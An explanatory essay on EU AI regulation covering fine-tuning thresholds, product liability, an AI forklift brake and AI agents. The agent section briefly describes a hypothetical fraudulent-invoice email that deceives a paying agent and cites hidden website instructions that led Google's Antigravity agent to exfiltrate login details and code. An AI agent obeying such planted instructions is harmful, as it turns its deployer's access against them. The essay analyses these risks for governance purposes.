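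The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third threshold is also only "indicative", so the European Commission could decide that a modification using little compute had changed a model significantly. But the Commission's published answers to common questions assure companies that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, and companies may understandably rely on that.

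### When the original figure is unknown

Model providers must document their training compute for the AI Office, but the documentation they must give companies that build on their models does not have to include it. The software company may therefore be unable to calculate a third of that figure. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of two thresholds. One is 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The other is 10^23 operations, above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as a general-purpose model.

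| Original model | Line for the modification | Compared with fine-tuning of 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, figure known | 10^25 | 10,000 times as much |
| Systemic risk, figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 3,300 times as much |
| No systemic risk, figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 | about 33 times as much |

A provider's secrecy can thus create duties for another company. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and does not count as posing systemic risk. The threshold based on that figure is 3 × 10^24 operations, but the fallback threshold, used when the figure is unknown, is about 90 times lower. A company that used 10^23 operations to modify the model would become a provider if the original figure was secret, but not if it was public. A company that knows the number of parameters and can guess the amount of training text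 may be able to estimate the original figure itself. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

It is also unclear how to count repeated changes. Four rounds of fine-tuning at 3 × 10^24 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold in the example, although each round alone is well below it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether such rounds add up. Orrick points to the Commission's emphasis on responsibility over a model's whole life, which is a reason to add them up. If they were counted separately, a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its work into stages.

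Some model providers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends in examples and the provider does the training on its own computers. The Commission says that who has modified the model in such a case may depend on who controls its parameters. If the original provider controls them, the result may still count as the same model, and the original provider must keep its documentation up to date. This would be sensible, since the provider can test the result before handing it over.

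### Duties above and below the line

A company whose changes make it the provider of the modified model has to document only those changes, including the new training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it generally needs a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifying company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. The model in the example was trained with well over 10^25 operations, so anyone who crosses its one-third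 threshold would normally have all these duties.

Below the threshold, the company has none of a model provider's duties. It may still be a system provider, but a repair assistant for bakeries is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act's risk management and testing requirements would not apply. The original provider must keep assessing systemic risks while the model is in use, and by implication this should include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which it can foresee. But if it has published the parameters publicly, it may never hear of the bakery assistant. Quite possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to check whether the modified model still warns people about moving machinery.

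### What compute does not measure

The one-third rule has the advantage that a company can work out its compute before it starts changing the model, without running any tests. An authority can also check the figure against records of computer use. However, the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The amount of compute used to modify a model is an imperfect proxy for danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes two ways a modification can increase risk: it can make the model more capable, or it can damage the original developer's safety features. Either can happen by accident. Using a third of the original compute is some evidence of greater capability, but it doesn't show whether the safety features still work, because small changes can weaken them, just as a worker can disable the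 guard on a large press in a few minutes.

The Commission's threshold may be too high even for catching gains in capability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended a 15% threshold for an American reporting rule, which President Trump has since revoked. For the model in the example, 15% would be 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the Commission's threshold. Narrow skills can improve with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three model families in which fine-tuning took under 10% of the original compute, including one that improved considerably at mathematics.

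The 15% line was meant to catch gains in general ability, and the bakery assistant would be thousands of times below that line too. If the Commission set a compute threshold low enough to catch the assistant, it would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

### Regulating the companies that modify models

A low threshold could impose a provider's duties on thousands of small companies, most of which make changes no more dangerous than teaching a model the vocabulary of their trade. Williams and colleagues note that the developers who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, work all over the world and are growing in number. Regulation tends to burden the smallest of them most. These developers also provide much of the technology's benefit, because the companies that build the models lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt them to every use.

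Small companies might not do the work well either, because they may know too little about the underlying model to identify the risks they have created. The original developer knows the model better but cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues consider three ways for governments to deal with this problem.

One option is to regulate the modifying companies directly, but only those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Such a company might have to test its modified model for new dangerous capabilities, or report risks and incidents. This puts the duty on the company that made the change, but someone has to write criteria for identifying dangerous modifications, and the amount of compute used is not enough on its own.

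Another option is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of later modifications, for example by building in safeguards or limiting the changes that customers can make. Regulators would then deal with a few large companies. A Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024 took roughly this approach. It treated a very large model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Versions with less fine-tuning remained derivatives of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that they did not cause catastrophic harm. The bill therefore gave somebody a duty whether or not the fine-tuning reached the threshold. However, this approach may make developers too restrictive, and a regulator may be unable to intervene directly when their safeguards fail.

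The remaining option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to companies that modify models, without passing new regulation. This burdens companies least but may be too weak.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both original developers and the companies that modify their models, and including the risks of modification in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor the companies that modify models and be ready to impose narrow duties on them if these companies can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

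This order is reasonable for models that stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can inspect a customer's training examples and test the resulting model. It is less convincing for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the original developer cannot reliably prevent modifications or withdraw the model after release. The developer's only dependable safeguard is to decide beforehand what to release, so the case for direct duties on at least some modifying companies is strongest for these models.

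### Who pays for an injury

The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to liability law. A company can therefore be far below the compute threshold and still have to pay for the harm its model causes.

The main EU law on this is the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Under both, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

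Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the maker's. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product.

Suppose the baker follows the assistant's advice and the arm crushes his hand. He must show that the assistant did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A question about cleaning is clearly foreseeable for a bakery assistant.

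The software company might reply that it supplied only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes mere information. This defence looks weaker for the assistant, because the baker is complaining about how the software generates its answers, but no court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

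If the assistant is a defective product, the software company is liable as its maker. The model provider can be liable too, because the directive covers makers of components, including software, that make the finished product defective. The baker can claim the full amount from either company, which matters if the software company has little money. How the two companies then share the cost depends on their contract and national law. The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design, not the model.

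### Control after the sale

Makers have traditionally also had the defence that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect results from something within the maker's control, such as a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. Another company's change can count as within the maker's control if the maker authorises or consents to it.

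A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service and runs the training itself would find it hard to deny control. If the software company downloads the model and trains it on its own computers, the provider cannot update that copy. It is less clear whether a licence that permits modifications amounts to consent.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, is liable as its maker. Where product safety law has no test for a substantial modification, the directive sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

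This test resembles the one for machines and does not depend on compute. Fine-tuning with 10^21 operations could therefore be substantial enough to make the software company liable for the modified model, even if it is too small to make the company a model provider under the AI Act.

A company that modifies a product can defend itself by proving that the damage relates to a part it did not change. This works well for a mixer with a new motor and an old, faulty cover, but badly for a fine-tuned model, because training on repair manuals can also affect how the model answers questions about safety, and nobody can point to a separate part that stayed the same. The best evidence may be for an expert to put the baker's question to both versions many times. If the original nearly always warns about the arm and the modified version rarely does, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. The baker would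 need access to both models, and a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company he is suing refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### Harm that the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The baker can claim for the injury to his hand, but the bakery cannot claim for its mixer or a lost week of production. If a fine-tuned recruitment model unfairly marks down a job applicant, the applicant has usually suffered none of the kinds of damage the directive covers.

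The directive also deals mainly with those who make and supply products, not organisations that only use them. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with claims against both groups. It would have kept national fault rules but made it easier to link fault to harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output.

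In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a deployer therefore still depend mostly on national law, which differs between member states, and on special rules such as those against discrimination. According to Blycha and colleagues, whether organisations that deploy AI agents should be liable without fault is still an open legal question. Until legislators settle it, someone harmed by a careless deployer may have to prove what went wrong inside a model that neither they nor the deployer made.

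## A forklift with AI-controlled braking

Proving what went wrong inside a model is even harder if nobody kept a record of what it did. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, illustrates this with a warehouse forklift. An AI system on the truck watches for people and applies the emergency brake when a collision is imminent. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system doesn't recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops the truck just in time. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can then establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault, because the truck gave no explanation and kept no record.

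This hypothetical case is a good test of the law, even though nobody is hurt in it. Machinery law binds the forklift's manufacturer, and worker protection law binds the warehouse. The AI Act could have bound both if the EU had not amended it in July 2026.

### What machinery law requires of the brake

A forklift sold in December 2026 comes under the Machinery Directive, which has no rules specifically for AI. The Directive requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or software must not lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement works well for a broken wire, but when an AI system misses a person, every part may be working as designed, and the manufacturer could argue that there was no fault. The manufacturer would still have a general duty to assess and reduce the risk of a collision.

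The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a machine's control system behaves in this way and works with some autonomy, the manufacturer must:

- include in its risk assessment the hazards that it can foresee from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve after the sale
- keep the machine within its defined task and space
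- make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe
- enable the machine to record data on its safety-related decisions, to be kept for one year.

The last of these requirements addresses much of the unionists' complaint. If it covers the imaginary forklift, a truck that stores no data is illegal. However, the data are recorded only to show an authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. Neither the driver nor the safety representative has a right to see them.

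The Regulation also requires an independent assessor for safety systems whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning, but it does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer might train its detector on a million images, fix the parameters and install the same version in every truck. Because the detector learns nothing more after delivery, the manufacturer could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves, and that the detector therefore needs neither the assessor nor the record of decisions. Many safety detectors are probably fixed in this way, because it would be hard to vouch for a brake that kept changing itself.

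Forklifts themselves are not on the Regulation's list of higher-risk machines, so the manufacturer could assess its own built-in detector if its argument succeeded, as the maker of a dough mixer assesses its own cover. But devices for detecting people are on the list, so another company that sells a detector separately must use an independent assessor unless it fully follows suitable harmonised standards.

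### What the AI Act would have added

Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an independent assessment. The uncertainty about fixed detectors therefore extends to the AI Act. If machinery law did not require an independent assessment for the forklift's detector, the AI Act's strict requirements might never have applied to it, regardless of what the EU did in 2026.

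If the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems had applied, the biggest addition would have concerned data. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. In a warehouse, that includes people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden behind a pallet. A detector trained mostly on people standing in open aisles may react too late to a colleague who steps out from behind boxes and is only partly visible at first. The Machinery Regulation has no comparable requirement for data quality. If sensor data control a safety function, it only requires the technical file to describe the data and testing, where appropriate.

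The AI Act adds less on records. High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That is half as long as machinery law requires for data on safety decisions, although the Act's logs have wider uses, including monitoring by the deployer. In the forklift case, a log may not be enough to identify the cause, because an entry such as "no person detected" fits a dirty camera and a badly trained model equally well. An investigator would also need the camera image, which neither law expressly requires the truck to store. If the person is clearly visible in it, the camera worked and the model failed, but only someone with access to the training data could find out why.

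The brake has to act within a fraction of a second, so the driver cannot provide human oversight by approving each decision. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, intervene, and remain aware that they may trust it too much. For the forklift, this might mean a warning light when the camera is dirty and a brake pedal that always overrides the software.

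Too much trust can be measured in metres. Suppose the truck travels at 10 km/h, or about 2.8 metres per second, and slows by 2.5 metres per second every second once the brakes engage. A driver who reacts after one second needs

2.8 × 1 + 2.8² ÷ (2 × 2.5) ≈ 4.3 metres

to stop. If the driver expects the truck to brake by itself and hesitates for another half second, the stopping distance grows to about 5.7 metres. An emergency brake that usually works could therefore make its own failures more dangerous.

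### How machinery left the main part of the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply only through the law for that sector. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

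The Commission had not planned this. The title of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, lists only the AI Act and the aviation regulation as laws to amend. According to Ståhl and Romani, parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the machinery change as an amendment tabled at short notice that remained contentious for a long time. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but that disagreement over Annex I delayed them. They were under pressure to finish because the high-risk duties they wanted to postpone were due to start in August.

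Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential requirements, through one or more delegated acts. These are laws that the Commission adopts under a power from Parliament and the Council, which can object to the text but cannot amend it. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act's.

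### What applies until August 2028

| Date of sale | Law that binds the manufacturer | Requirements specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | Machinery Directive | none |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | those on self-evolving behaviour |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation with the delegated acts | those on self-evolving behaviour, plus requirements that reflect the AI Act |

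The only parts of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk AI in machines are the rule for deciding whether a system is high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and the Act's final provisions. Under the new article, a member state may let a manufacturer test an AI brake in a working warehouse before selling it, if the state first sets detailed rules for such tests. Read literally, the amendment also removes the employer's duty to help staff understand AI for the forklift's brake, though the duty still applies to a chatbot in the warehouse office.

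Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements of machinery law. This helps little because most of those standards do not exist yet.

The Commission's deadline is 2 August 2028. If it misses that date, the amendment provides no fallback, and the AI Act's requirements would not revive. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission needs to adopt the text by about the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers will need the text earlier, since they cannot collect new training images and repeat months of testing in a few weeks.

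### Whether manufacturers faced a double assessment

Industry argues that a forklift manufacturer would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. Both require a risk assessment, technical documentation, records and protection against tampering. But they define a safety component differently and set different periods for keeping records. A small manufacturer would have had to work out which rule was stricter on each point, probably with a lawyer's help.

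The European Parliament and Council accepted this argument only cautiously. They write in the preamble that the two laws "might lead to overlaps", but don't estimate the cost. They also note that the AI Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it, because the requirements address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on AI systems.

The manufacturer would also have needed only one conformity assessment. For products in Section A, the AI Act's requirements form part of the assessment under the product law, so one assessor can check both. The Act lets a company combine the two sets of risk management, documentation and quality procedures. The assessor would have needed competence in AI, which could have caused delays and higher fees, but it will need much of that competence under the delegated acts too. "Double assessment" is therefore an exaggeration.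 The stronger complaint is that the manufacturer would have had to read and compare two sets of rules and keep up with changes to both.

The same amendment includes a milder remedy for that problem. For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements it can limit because product law already protects people at least as well. The EU could have done the same for machinery, removing actual duplicates and leaving the rest of the Act in place. The advantage of moving machinery to Section B is that manufacturers will eventually find all the requirements in one law, but they have to wait for the Commission to write part of it.

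### Whether workers lost protection

Ståhl and Romani argue that the amendment leaves AI safety functions in machines without an equivalent set of AI rules for up to two years. They are right that no AI-specific requirements apply to a forklift sold before 20 January 2027. For the period after that, they overstate their case by saying the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It has none for data governance, but it does have them for records if the brake counts as self-evolving.

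The gap before August 2028 comes from the EU's postponement of the AI Act's duties for AI in products, not from the move to Section B. Those duties were due to start in August 2027, and the amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every product that stayed in Section A. If machinery had stayed there, the forklift's manufacturer would have had the same extra year. The unions' complaint about the delay is therefore about the postponement.

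Ståhl and Romani's worry that the Commission will later adopt a watered-down version of Article 10 is better founded. A manufacturer of medical devices already knows what Article 10 will require of its data, but a forklift manufacturer knows only that the Commission must "reflect" Article 10, a word that leaves room for a weaker text. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to publish a timetable and show how it will carry over each safeguard, which would also help manufacturers. They also point out that standards cannot fill the gap in the meantime, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and cannot create one.

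The unionists also warn that any further narrowing of the term "safety component" could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The present definition covers such braking because it includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any component whose failure endangers people. The amendment excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

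A manufacturer might still make the weak argument that its brake is a "driver assistance" feature, so a failure leaves the truck no more dangerous than one without it. It could point out that the driver in the example stopped in time. But an emergency brake has no purpose except safety, and drivers come to rely on it. A regulator could rule out the argument in one sentence of guidance.

The loss of the employer's duties is more lasting. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the warehouse, as deployer of a high-risk system, would have had the same duties to oversee it and report risks as the bakery chain will have for its recruitment tool. Article 26 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machines, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Including those duties in the acts would also be difficult, because the essential requirements of machinery law bind manufacturers, not users.

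Since nobody was hurt in the near miss, it would not have counted as a serious incident, and the manufacturer would not have had to report it. But the warehouse would have had reason to think that the brake presented a risk, so it would have had a duty to tell the manufacturer and the authority. The 2026 amendment removed that duty for machines.

### What the warehouse has to assess

The warehouse operator still has general duties under worker protection law, such as assessing the risks of the trucks and consulting workers before introducing the trucks. These duties apply whether or not the trucks contain AI, and regardless of what counts as self-evolving.

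The Work Equipment Directive also allows only suitably trained workers to drive self-propelled vehicles. The employer must organise the work to keep people on foot out of the area where the trucks operate, and if people have to be there, it must take measures to prevent injuries. The warehouse should therefore start with barriers, marked walkways and mirrors at blind corners, and treat the AI brake as a backup. It should not remove a barrier because the new trucks can detect people, since the barrier protects everyone and the brake works only most of the time.

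It is much harder for an employer to find out how often the brake works. Suppose the safety officer pushes a dummy into a truck's path 30 times and the truck stops every time. The officer can then be 95% confident only that the brake misses fewer than about 10% of such cases. Getting that figure down to 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss. Even that might not be enough, because if people step in front of the warehouse's trucks 20 times a day, a brake that misses 1% of them fails about once every five days. The tests also leave out people who are crouching, carrying boxes or wearing dark jackets unless somebody thinks to include them.

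The employer therefore depends on the manufacturer for reliability figures, as it does for noise figures. Before buying, it can at least ask how often the detector missed people in tests, in what light and at what speed, and whether the tests included partly hidden people. It can also ask for a contract that requires the truck to store the relevant data after an emergency and lets the warehouse and its safety representatives see the data, but only a large buyer is likely to get such terms.

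After the near miss, the warehouse should review its risk assessment and consider taking the truck out of use until a competent person has inspected it. The truck also needs an inspection after any modification that may have made the brake unsafe, including a software update. But the directives do not require the warehouse to tell the manufacturer about the near miss.

### Software that manages the driver

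The data that could explain a failed brake could also be used to watch the driver. Suppose the warehouse buys fleet software that assigns each driver's next job, counts pallets per hour and records every hard stop. To meet the hourly pallet target, a driver speeds up from 10 to 14 km/h. On the assumptions above, the truck now needs about 6.9 metres to stop instead of 4.3. If the software also marks drivers down for hard braking, they have a reason to brake late.

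If this software uses AI to evaluate individual drivers, the AI Act lists it as high-risk, and the warehouse will have a deployer's duties for it from December 2027. Those duties include arranging human oversight, which, oddly, the Act will not require for the software that brakes the truck.

Fleet software may also follow fixed rules, which can put it outside the Act's definition of AI. Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct or evaluate workers. According to the EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service, the EU law that covers it consists of the AI Act, the general data protection rules, and safeguards in the Platform Work Directive. Those safeguards protect only people who work for digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection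 law and still set targets too high to meet safely.

The Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. Parliament asked for legislation in its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. In a reply quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission promised a legislative act, pending consultation of trade unions and employers' organisations.

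The second round of that consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it covered algorithmic management, safety and health, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The aims for algorithmic management are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

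Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. It had not done so by 5 December 2026. After adoption, Parliament and the Council will have to negotiate the text, and if it is a directive, member states will then need time to put it into national law. A warehouse is therefore unlikely to have new duties under the proposal before the delegated acts for machinery are due.

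The idea that employers should remain responsible for software supplied by an outside company comes from Aloisi and De Stefano, not from a Commission text. They also want the supplier to be accountable for the software's flaws. Employers would have to assess risks to safety, equality and autonomy before and during use, and suspend harmful systems.

Much of this is already law where safety is concerned. The warehouse must protect its drivers from a dangerous work rate whether a manager or a program sets it, and it cannot escape that duty by blaming the software company. The proposal would add more protection against harms that worker protection law does not clearly cover, such as an unfair rota or a bad score based on wrong data. A duty to suspend harmful software would also be clearer than the Framework Directive's general principles. The proposal might not apply to the emergency brake at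 all, because the brake does not manage workers.

Aloisi and De Stefano consider consultation too weak and want collective bargaining over the design and introduction of such systems. They cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The experiment was small, and it concerned the consultation they consider too weak. But there is a practical reason to involve drivers early in the warehouse. They know where people step out from behind the boxes and can say so before anyone sets the target or positions the camera.

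## An AI agent connected to a company's own systems

Unlike the forklift's AI system, which only brakes, an AI agent can do almost any job for which a company gives it access. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can act by themselves to pursue complex goals, with limited human oversight. A chatbot drafts an email for the user to send, whereas an agent can send the email, read the reply and act on it.

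*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user of an agent sets only the goal, and the agent works out the steps. The agent can also use software tools, call on other AI systems for help and act directly on outside systems, for example by making a payment.

Agents can do most of a job well and the rest badly. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found suppliers for drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

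### A false invoice

Suppose the bakery chain buys an agent to order ingredients and pay suppliers. A software company makes the agent, which runs on a much larger company's general-purpose model. The chain connects the agent to its email through one firm's software and to its bank account through another's. It lets the agent pay up to €20,000 without approval.

An email arrives that seems to come from the chain's flour supplier. It contains an invoice for €18,400, a new account number and a note that the chain's finance office has already confirmed the change. The agent finds a matching order, treats the note as confirmation and pays the new account. Two weeks later the real supplier asks to be paid.

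The hazard came from combining the parts, as on the production line built from three makers' machines, even though no part of the software broke down. Any stranger can email the chain, and what they write can now lead to a payment. Each company controlled something that affected this hazard.

| Company | What it controlled | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | how readily the model believes or obeys text in a document | that this customer lets the agent spend €20,000 |
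| Software company (system provider) | the steps between reading an invoice and paying it, and the agent's logs | how the provider trained the model |
| Supplier of the email connection | which details of the sender reach the agent | that an email can trigger a payment |
| Supplier of the payment connection | checks on the payee's name, and delays for new accounts | whether the flour supplier had really changed banks |
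| Bakery chain (deployer) | the agent's access, its spending limit and who approves payments | how often the model believes a false note |

The cheapest protection would probably have been a rule requiring someone to phone the supplier before the first payment to a new account. The software company could have built this in, or the chain could have insisted on it. The rule works no matter how convincing the fraudster's email is, whereas training a model to distrust such emails only makes the fraud less likely to succeed.

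The AI Act requires very little of most of these companies. Paying invoices is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so neither the software company nor the chain has the duties that apply to high-risk tools, such as those used for recruitment. The suppliers of the two connections have no role in the Act. The model provider, however, must document its model and, if the model poses systemic risk, manage that risk.

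The answer might change if the software company sold its agent for office work in general. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The software company could then have strict duties because its agent can rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The agent's ability to empty a bank account would not trigger those duties.

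### How well the Act's roles fit

Both papers find that no company in such a chain knows enough to manage the whole risk. Reed and colleagues say that the company using an agent may be unaware of a danger because its suppliers keep what they know confidential or do not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also appear only when the suppliers' products work together, as with the invoice.

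Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system has clear limits and fairly stable risks when it goes on sale, but an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives afterwards. They focus on agents that are high-risk systems and run on a model with systemic risk, where the Act is strictest, and still find gaps. The purchasing agent is even less regulated than the agents they study.

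They object that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, which many tasks lack, such as sharing out scarce housing assistance. This matters less for the purchasing agent, because an invoice is either genuine or false. Their doubts about human oversight are more relevant. The Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar, but stopping the agent does not recover money that has left the account.

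They think tool suppliers may be the hardest part of the problem. An agent's abilities depend on its tools, but the firms that make them are neither model providers nor system providers. The Act leaves the matter mostly to contracts between those firms and the providers of high-risk systems, so even this arrangement does not cover the purchasing agent's connections.

The papers disagree about whether regulation requires too much or too little of the company that uses the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act requires too little of deployers, who have perhaps the greatest ability to control an agent in use. For example, deployers need not plan for somebody hijacking their agent. The paper cites a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect login details and code and send them out. Reed and colleagues complain that regulation leaves users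 answerable for risks "they cannot understand or control".

Much of this disagreement comes from the laws they study. The AI Act puts most duties on suppliers. Reed and colleagues also examine data protection law and British rules on finance and online platforms, which mainly bind the company that uses the AI. They describe a Dutch tax authority system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected this defence.

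Both complaints apply to the bakery chain, which chose the €20,000 limit but could not know how easily the model could be tricked. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible and add duties for its suppliers. Microsoft, itself a large supplier of AI services, funded their research, but such a funder would not be expected to want suppliers regulated.

They also differ on whether the Act is too rigid or too loose. Reed and colleagues argue that its detailed rules on process encourage companies to tick boxes. Gardhouse and colleagues object that providers may choose whatever measures they consider "appropriate", and that the standards will set no threshold for sufficient accuracy. These criticisms are compatible, because the Act is detailed about what companies must document but vague about how well their products must work.

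A deeper disagreement is about who should analyse the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have more experts, and want the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that companies already report. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can get enough expertise and suggest that the major AI companies may have to do the analysis. Those companies have the experts, but they would be judging the dangers of their own products. Given the press brake accident, it would be unwise to rely on a maker's assurance without an outside check.

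Reed and colleagues offer a more practical approach to contracts than the voluntary templates the AI Office may publish. British financial rules require firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data. Because all regulated firms had to ask for these terms, suppliers began to offer them as standard. A similar rule for companies that connect agents to payments would spare a small bakery from having to negotiate such terms alone.

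### The theft from Binance

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the company's own AI tools during the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's digital wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fake company and interviewed him several times, once by video with a supposed chief executive. Then they asked him to download a coding test, which infected his computer.

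On 20 October the attackers used that computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

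The AI tool appears in only one step of this account. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an article on a small news site, notes that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. The findings are also preliminary and await independent review. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, and that the risks it exposed include failures in workplace AI security.

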